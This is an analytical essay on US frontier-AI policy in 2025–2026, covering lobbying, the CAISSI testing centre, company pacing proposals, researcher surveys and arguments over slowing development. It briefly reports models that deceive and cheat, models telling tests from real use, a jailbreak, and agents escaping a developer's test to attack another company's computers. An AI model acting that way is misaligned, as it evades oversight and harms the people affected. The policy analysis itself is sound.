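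The respondents chose themselves, so the responses are not a representative snapshot of American opinion, as Carvão and colleagues claim they are. The "civil society" label is also very loose, covering private individuals along with trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase. And the filter may have hidden some of the strongest opposition to AI. One discarded comment, though vague as policy advice, clearly stated that AI had no place in America's future.

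The IAPP compared the plan with the comments, focusing on 755 from organisations. The White House adopted popular requests for AI education, more data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out federal privacy legislation and guardrails on high-risk uses, which many organisations had requested. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, which the plan does not mention.

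So the number of people making a request had little to do with whether the White House granted it. Before the plan came out, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said she expected it to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", as Fortune (2025) reported. She was partly right, but the White House also emphasised fighting "woke AI", which few of the organisations had raised. Trump had also ordered the removal of barriers to AI two weeks before the consultation opened, so the plan may have matched the companies' wishes because they persuaded him or because he already agreed with them.

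### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

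Companies that mainly build frontier models spend less on lobbying than the big technology companies, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

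The Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest products off the market during the company's record quarter for lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists had been working on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and had met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Some of the money may have been spent on getting the controls lifted, so we cannot tell from the quarterly total whether lobbying failed in early June or worked later in the month.

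Lobbying totals have other weaknesses as evidence. A company's total covers everything it lobbies about, which for Meta includes much besides frontier models, and does not show whether the company asked for more rules or fewer. It also leaves out some of the most effective contacts. Federal law does not require people to register as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying, so a chief executive can telephone the president without the call appearing in any disclosure.

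Gifts to causes the president cares about are even harder to interpret. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, and that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the White House ballroom. Such gifts may help donors get a hearing, but OpenAI still had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

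The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

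Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars were behind the wider struggle over AI rules. The effect of the election spending is very hard to determine, because voters chose between candidates who differed on many other subjects and groups tend to back people who would probably have won anyway. The threat of an expensive campaign may matter more than the campaign itself. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials had interpreted a similar 2023 announcement by Andreessen Horowitz as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

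### Where officials get technical advice

The government needs its own experts to check what companies tell it, and it has few. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent twice CAISSI's annual budget on lobbying in three months, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

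The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has held both jobs. At some point before August the centre stopped publishing its findings about how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress asked why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's account that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.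 The two accounts support each other, though neither explains exactly who can now overrule whom.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that the testers will gain prominence, and perhaps money, if they work closer to the president. Both could happen. The centre has never had a court's independence, because it has always belonged to a department whose head the president can dismiss, so its director could have come under the same pressure at Commerce.

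The end of publication is the bigger loss. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. Buyers can check a car's rating no matter who runs that agency. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, other researchers could check it for errors and for bias toward American companies. There are good reasons to withhold some results, such as working methods of attack, but they don't require withholding how well a model's safeguards performed.

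The security agencies, which run the classified test under the June order, publish nothing about it. If officials treat two models differently, outsiders cannot check whether the test scores justified the difference. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they would need.

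Much of the government's knowledge still comes from the companies. Anthropic told officials what Mythos could do, Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the June controls, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses. The companies acted responsibly, but this also means that officials depend on them to volunteer bad news about their own products or, in Amazon's case, the products of a company it had invested in.

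### Sacks and the other advisers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Craft Ventures, was Trump's adviser on AI and crypto from January 2025 to March 2026. He helped lead the campaign against state AI laws. He calls himself a techno-realist and has compared trying to stop technology to "ordering the tides to stop", as Fortune reported. He argues that if the United States does not build something, somebody else will.

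Sacks kept his job at Craft while he advised the president. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Light regulation would probably help many of those companies. His spokeswoman called the suggestion of a conflict of interest false and said he had followed the rules for part-time government employees. According to the ethics waivers the White House had granted him, he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in the industry. The White House also said his expertise was valuable to the president.

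The waivers resolve the legal question about Sacks's investments better than the practical question of whether those investments influence his advice. An adviser can follow every ethics rule and still think like an investor. But owning shares in start-ups doesn't make Sacks's argument about foreign competitors any stronger or weaker. Vance's advice about companies that ask for regulation applies equally to investors who oppose it.

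Sacks's influence had limits. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, judged the June order substantially the same as the draft whose signing he had helped to stop. Sean Cooksey, one of its managing directors, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Cooksey was Vance's counsel before he joined BGR, an example of people moving between government and the firms that lobby it.

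By the autumn, the people most involved in AI policy had changed. Clayton ran the task force, Kratsios and Cairncross were taking charge of the testers, and Wiles and Bessent were also closely involved in the decisions. None of the five came to government from a frontier AI company.

### What the public wants

Polls on the pace of AI find much more support for caution than the White House has shown. A small majority favoured a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026. The question did not mention what people would give up for a slowdown, which may have made them more likely to agree.

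In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The wording favours the cautious side a little, because data security is popular for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Neither option mentions China, the administration's main argument for speed.

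People may also dislike AI for local reasons. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune, about a third of Americans said data centres do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. A politician could respond to these concerns by moving a data centre or lowering electricity bills, without restricting frontier models.

A large majority in a poll also does not necessarily put pressure on politicians, because someone who tells Gallup that AI needs rules may vote on prices or immigration. The 9% on the other side include investors and executives who follow draft orders closely and have the money to try to influence them.

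### Five explanations compared

Each of five influences could account for some of the government's behaviour, and each makes predictions that the record can partly test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | No slowing at home; strict limits on what China can get | The chip controls of 2022; Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 | The sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China |
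| Company influence | The rules that leading companies want, or none | A voluntary Accord; the shorter review in the June order | The June controls; the refusal of a slowdown that several companies requested |
| Security agencies' findings | More caution after new evidence; equal treatment of equally capable models | The turn to government review after Mythos | Different treatment of Mythos and GPT-5.5 |
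| Individual advisers | Sudden changes when somebody gains or loses access | The cancelled signing in May | A nearly identical order 12 days later |
| Voters | More caution as public worry grows, above all before an election | An Accord five weeks before the midterms | The order against state AI laws; the "hoax" call in September |

Rivalry with China best explains what stayed the same between the Biden and Trump administrations. Both presidents wanted to beat China, and neither asked an American company to train a weaker model. The rivalry cannot explain why their policies differed, because both faced it. Biden required developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump abolished that requirement.

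The chip trade is harder to explain by rivalry with China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that put rivalry first would be expected to block the sales, since Chinese developers lack computing power. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. If both selling the chips and banning them count as competing with China, very little about chip policy can be predicted from rivalry.

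The June controls are the clearest evidence against company influence. Technology investors and executives had donated heavily to Trump, expecting him to leave the industry alone. By late June some executives considered his ad hoc restrictions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report summarised in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). A trade group asked for a formal process. PYMNTS noted that some companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it imposed controls on them too.

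In September the heads of several leading developers supported a slowdown and did not get one. But technology companies have different interests. Nvidia sells more chips if training continues, and Meta wants to release open models. Almost any decision will please some large technology company, so the explanation that company interests shape government policy is worth testing only if it specifies beforehand which company and what that company wants. Applied to the leading developers of frontier models, it explains the government's decisions in June and September poorly. It better explains the form of the measures, since those the companies accepted were voluntary and placed few duties on them.

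The security agencies' findings could explain the timing of the change in 2026. In March the White House was advising Congress against a new AI regulator, and by early June it had a system for reviewing new models. Mythos appeared in between. But if evidence of danger were all that mattered, officials should have treated GPT-5.5 much like Mythos, since the two had similar test results. That they didn't is the strongest evidence against this explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody outside the government can rule out that classified tests found a larger gap.

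Individual advisers seem to affect the timing and details of a decision more than its direction. Sacks helped delay a signing by 12 days and shortened a review, but the preference for light regulation predates his appointment. Vought put it in writing in 2020, and Trump still held it in September 2026, six months after Sacks left his post. The turn toward reviewing models began within weeks of Sacks's departure, which could be evidence that advisers do affect direction. But Mythos arrived in the same weeks and could also explain the turn, and the timing supports both explanations equally.

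Voters explain the government's actions less well than the other four do, at least before the election. Most Americans wanted rules even if they slowed development, but Trump spent 2025 removing rules and trying to stop the states from making more. The Accord might have been a response to public worry, because it gave him something to show voters before the midterms. But the task force published its timetable a month after the election, when that motive had largely gone. The summer's break-ins would explain both the Accord and the timetable without any electoral motive.

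A tentative explanation is that rivalry with China made a slowdown unacceptable, Mythos made officials want some control over releases, and advisers and companies then bargained over the terms. This explanation fits most of the episodes, but it was put together after the events, and other combinations of causes would fit nearly as well.

### Why the record cannot settle it

The explanations overlap too much to separate. Companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the US lose the race with China, as Wei and colleagues found, so an official who cites China may be repeating a lobbyist's argument or stating his own belief. Security agencies learn about new dangers partly from companies, and Sacks was both an adviser and an investor. Any of the explanations would have led to the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, for example, since companies had lobbied for a shorter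 period, Sacks had asked for one, and Trump was worried about the lead over China.

There are also very few cases to study, since the administration made perhaps a dozen important decisions about frontier models between January 2025 and December 2026, all under one president. Several of the five explanations will therefore fit whatever happened. Comparing presidents helps only a little, because the models changed as much as the people in government did between 2023 and 2026.

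Access to more documents would help explain the government's position more than new theories would. The most useful would be the framework for reviewing models, a record of the reasons for the June letter, and a record of Trump's calls before he cancelled the May signing. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin to request a president's papers five years after he leaves office, but he can restrict access to confidential advice for up to 12 years. If Trump serves until January 2029, historians may have to wait until 2041 to read what his advisers told him about Mythos, and longer for anything that is still classified.

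## How the government's position compares with those of AI companies and researchers

In early 2025 the leading AI companies asked the US government for much of what it already planned to do, but by late 2026 the heads of several wanted more caution than the White House would accept. Independent researchers were divided throughout.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

OpenAI's head of global affairs opened the company's filing for the AI Action Plan with a quotation from Trump's order on American dominance in AI (Lehane, 2025). In the filing, OpenAI called for "the freedom to innovate in the national interest" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also proposed that AI companies get some relief from state rules in exchange for voluntarily giving the federal government access to their models (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025).

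In this trade, OpenAI was asking for a law to limit regulation, while companies' action on safety would be voluntary. Limiting regulation would probably have needed an act of Congress, but a company that volunteered access could later withdraw it. Two years earlier, Altman had told senators to consider licensing.

Anthropic (2025) also began its filing with American dominance, writing that the company "strongly supports" the effort to strengthen it. The company wanted an enormous expansion of electricity supply for data centres. But it also wanted the government to build up its own ability to test models for national security risks and to tighten controls on chip exports, Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. It considered this urgent because it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early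 2027, according to Anthropic's summary of the filing. When the plan came out, Anthropic praised its sections on testing and infrastructure but still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models and complained that export rules burdened American cloud companies. Meta defended open models, as did the AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM launched in 2023. The Alliance wanted the government to give priority to open models in its own work.

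None of the four companies asked the government to slow development. The safety positions they shared were narrower and more technical. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include all four, told the White House that it focuses on the most significant risks to national security and public safety. Three months later, Lutnick told CAISI to focus on similar risks.

### From testing to pace

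OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on reviewing new models. It wanted a civilian agency, CAISI, to do the testing that Trump had assigned mainly to the NSA (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). Lehane also worried that companies would not know when a model had reached the threshold for review. Altman nevertheless said that the order "gets the balance right". At that point, OpenAI and the White House disagreed about who should examine models, but hardly disagreed about how fast to develop them.

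In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count on its page later reached 1,171. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

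ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the signed text as a call to slow down. But in the text, the signers wanted the option to buy time, which does not mean they wanted to use it yet. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing mechanisms for this voluntarily, before the government got involved.

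Amodei went further in September. In his essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and said that it did not mean halting training. He set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
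2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support for legal reasons, chiefly antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The first step began as a voluntary act, the second depends partly on law and the third is diplomacy. Trump has taken a small part of the third step. During Xi's September visit, the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

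Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023. But a supporter of the earlier pause could answer that governments would by now have had three years' practice at checking whether companies complied with it.

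Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace so that capabilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He favoured federal safety requirements but wanted companies to start without waiting for them. Musk also responded favourably, but such a response commits no one to much. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched a new AI company within months.

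A week after Altman's reply, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, led by the United States. The first of the company's listed goals includes building an automated AI researcher and working on alignment with its help. Amodei's November sequel proposes legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people in control. Both companies say people must stay involved in this process, so their aims may be compatible. But Amodei's main reason for slowing down is automated research, which OpenAI sees partly as a means to safety.

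By November Amodei was clearly asking for legislation. His other principles for it were risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and a way to pace development across the whole frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that any federal act should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. These two positions are nearly the opposite of the trade OpenAI had offered in 2025.

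### A limit that companies could measure

Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong precautionary principle does. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies individually adopt common limits, which would make the limits voluntary.

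Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If training raises the probability to 1/6, the loss falls to about 1.79 and the perplexity to 6. Under a limit, companies would not be allowed to train a model below an agreed perplexity until they could show that people could still monitor it.

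Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one has since learned to break into computers.

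This is a serious flaw if perplexity is the only measure, but less serious if companies also test finished models. Pachocki had proposed using other measurements as well. Kaplan's response was also voluntary, and neither company could make Google, Meta or a Chinese developer accept a limit.

When a company volunteers for outside review, the public may be unable to check the evidence behind the reviewer's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern for anyone who wants a slower race. A government examiner with a legal duty of secrecy could see such evidence and act on it, whereas readers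 of METR's assessment mostly have to trust METR.

### Whether the calls serve the companies

Vance said in September that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like a Trojan horse. Critics with very different politics agreed with him. Trent (2026) writes in the blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing frontier AI development "functions like a moat", and Quartz read an earlier Amodei essay on AI's dangers partly as a positioning statement.

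Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more careful version of this argument. He agreed with Amodei that competition encourages companies to take risks, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. He objected to letting companies set the pace, and that objection supports government regulation more than it supports Trump's refusal.

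A limit on AI development can help either the leading company or its rivals, depending on how it is designed. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale of capability, its rival scores 80, and each improves by up to 10 points a year. A limit on the rate of improvement keeps the leader 20 points ahead indefinitely. A ceiling of 110 makes the leader wait after one year, and the rival catches up two years later. Amodei, whose company leads, asked for limits on the rate of progress, while OpenAI, which was behind, proposed ceilings. Each proposal suits its author's position, but that doesn't prove a selfish motive, since a person who fears recursive self-improvement has good reason to limit its speed.

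The charge of self-interest is disputed. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies not at the frontier, which a company trying to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to do. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", but this is the company's own account, and nobody has published the size of the loss.

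Warnings are better evidence when they hurt the people who give them. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He gained no commercial advantage by saying so, so marketing does not explain his warning, though he may still be wrong about the danger.

### What researchers say when somebody asks them

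*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues from the research group AI Impacts and several universities ran in autumn 2023. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI that outperforms people at every task would lead in the long run to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

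The survey also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Respondents agreed much more on safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it higher priority.

A response rate of 15% could bias the results, because researchers who worry about the long term may be more likely to answer. The organisers tried to limit this by paying respondents and by not mentioning extinction in the invitation. The answers about pace are also over three years old, from a time when many respondents had barely used an AI agent and none had seen one attack another company.

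Newer surveys are smaller or ask about something else. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States found through AI conferences. About 56% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, almost the same share as among the public. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effects. Pew cautioned that the results represent only the experts who answered. The question about regulation did not mention frontier models or the pace of development.

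The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). The respondents were mostly academics and had chosen to take part. About 70% opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until people could fully control such systems. Full control is a very demanding condition, so some of them might support a halt with a milder one. Three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and people who do not expect a technology soon have little reason to stop work on it.

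The Forecasting Research Institute studies predictions rather than preferences. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but their forecasts hardly converged.

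Both groups underestimated near-term AI progress. When the institute checked the early results in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that July. Forecasters who feared AI more were not clearly better at the short-term questions.

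The institute now runs a standing panel, which started with 339 experts in computing, industry, economics and policy. Because it invites and keeps the same people, it has no response rate like that of a one-off survey. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This is a late milestone because it covers every such occupation. An AI could automate AI research, or take over much of the internet, long before it outperformed nearly all judges and diplomats.

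### Why a forecast of risk is not a vote

Whether researchers favour a slowdown depends on how much they think it would change the risk, so the 5% figure does not show that they want one, though people often cite it that way. One researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think that a year's delay would lower it only to 19%. Another may start from 5% and think that the same delay would lower it to 2%. The second is less worried but has three times as much reason to want the delay. A third may expect an American delay to raise the risk from 10% to 12% by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

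People's positions also depend on their values. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may accept a risk that others would refuse, because they consider the patients who would die during a delay.

Trent reports that Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with him and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Hubinger stayed, although their forecasts were apparently similar. They seem to have disagreed about whether a worried person can do more good inside a frontier company or outside it.

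### Letters and a report by committee

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause quickly, but it did not specify how anyone would verify a pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major developer announced a pause.

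The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, was shorter and stricter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. This is a strong precautionary rule because development would stay illegal until its proponents made their case. It has no cost-benefit test or end date. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with former officials, religious leaders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon.

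Signatories are not a representative sample, because organisers send a letter to people who are likely to agree and nobody counts those who read it and decline. Even 1,171 employees are a small part of the workforce of companies that include Google and Meta. A letter can still show that some people who know the subject well hold a view. The July statement showed that the leaders of several companies worried about the pace of development, so they could no longer easily say that only outsiders did.

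A committee that has to agree on every sentence avoids some of this selection. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. More than 100 experts wrote it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The experts made no policy recommendations. They found that several developers had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

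The writers reported that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, and judged that existing systems could not yet cause it, though the relevant abilities were improving. The break-ins five months later bear on that judgement, because agents acted together outside their instructions on another company's computers, but do not show that people had permanently lost control.

The report also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench a useless rule if it acts early but may act too late if it waits for proof. American officials from both parties could accept that description, but Time reported that the United States declined to back the report, unlike the year before.

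### The academic case for slowing and the case against

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in the journal Science in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued for stronger government powers over AI. They wrote that companies were spending far more on making AI capable than on making it safe, and that nobody knew how to ensure that a very capable autonomous system would pursue the goals its makers intended. They argued that governments needed legal authority before such systems arrived, which might happen quickly, so that regulators would be ready to license development, limit how much a system may do on its own and halt work in response to worrying abilities. They also wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

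In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very rapid progress in the laboratory would change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They separate inventing a method from building useful products with it and from persuading people and institutions to adopt those products. They say the later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies need reliability and have to reorganise their work.

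They therefore prefer resilience (better defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers) to "nonproliferation" (limits on who can have powerful models). The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so limits become harder to enforce. And if only a few companies are allowed to build such models, a failure at one of them affects everybody.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is weaker against the danger that arose in July. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it, and hospitals' caution about new software does not stop an agent that escapes during a developer's test. They could fairly answer that this was a failure of containment, which ordinary security practices can fix. But someone would still have to check those practices inside the company before there is a product. Incident reports would help, but they would come after the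 first attack.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licensing depends on tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and that regulators lack both the tests and the staff. Licensing may then protect established companies without protecting the public. Stanford HAI (2025), in a joint filing with two other Stanford centres, likewise asked the White House for evidence-based policy that protected Americans "without stifling innovation", and for support for open models.

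Others fear that a successful restriction would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if the government let only approved organisations develop or use the strongest models, those organisations would gain enormous power over everyone else. OpenAI's Altman also warned in *Our principles* (2026) that power might end up in few hands. The events of June 2026 support Howard's argument, since Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Anthropic's strongest model while the public could not use even the safer version.

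However, the objection applies much more to control over access than to a slower pace. A slowdown that held back the leading developers and left existing models on sale would not give anyone a stronger tool than the public had. An absence of rules does not spread power widely either when a frontier training run costs more than most countries could pay. The objection is hardest to answer when companies negotiate a limit among themselves, because the most powerful businesses then write the rule.

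A pause can also create problems when it ends. Chips and ideas accumulate while developers are not allowed to train larger models, so the first model trained afterwards may be a much bigger jump than anyone has experience handling. A gradual limit on growth, which is closer to what Amodei wants, largely avoids this.

### The five questions applied

| Question | Biden administration | Trump administration | Leading companies | Researchers |
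|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would it slow? | No American model; Chinese development, through chip controls | Access to particular models in 2026; no American training | In 2025, nothing; since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI would slow capabilities if rivals did too | No agreement: in 2023 about as many wanted faster progress as slower |
| Which risk? | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with discrimination and fraud | Losing to China; misuse for cyberattacks; since September, break-ins by models | Loss of control as AI builds AI; cyber and biological misuse | Misuse, malfunction and social harm; wide disagreement about extinction |
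| What triggers action? | More than 10^26 operations in training | A secret cyber test, or an alarming report | A capability limit that nobody has yet set | For some, any work on superintelligence; for others, evidence of harm |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The government, helped by companies' reports | Usually officials; Anthropic in June 2026 | The developer, before it passes a limit | The developer, for those who signed the 2025 statement; the regulator, for many critics of licensing |
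| Does it bind? | Reporting did; testing did not | Not on paper; in practice sometimes | Anthropic wants a law; OpenAI wants federal rules and voluntary action meanwhile | Most experts in Pew's survey feared too little regulation, but did not choose a form |

The companies' column mostly describes Anthropic and OpenAI, because they have published the most detailed proposals on the pace of AI development. Google's Hassabis supported Amodei's call, and Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but neither company has committed to a limit.

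The Biden and Trump administrations, AI companies and researchers all support testing models for cyber and biological dangers. Biden's institute did it, Trump's Action Plan recommended it, the companies' joint forum works on it, and the international report relies on it. Testing is easy to support because it costs little compared with training a model, hostile governments' interest in the same weapons makes it a matter of national defence, and it doesn't require an opinion about superintelligence.

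The positions diverge on what should happen after a test goes badly. Under Biden's order, the company decided what to do, and it still does under Trump's unless officials use another law. OpenAI proposes that the company wait until it has better safeguards, while Bengio and Hinton want a regulator who can order it to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the systems that a dangerous model might attack.

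The administration and the companies also disagree about training. Basu summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies accepted those terms, but two months later OpenAI proposed a limit that would sometimes prevent them from going ahead with training.

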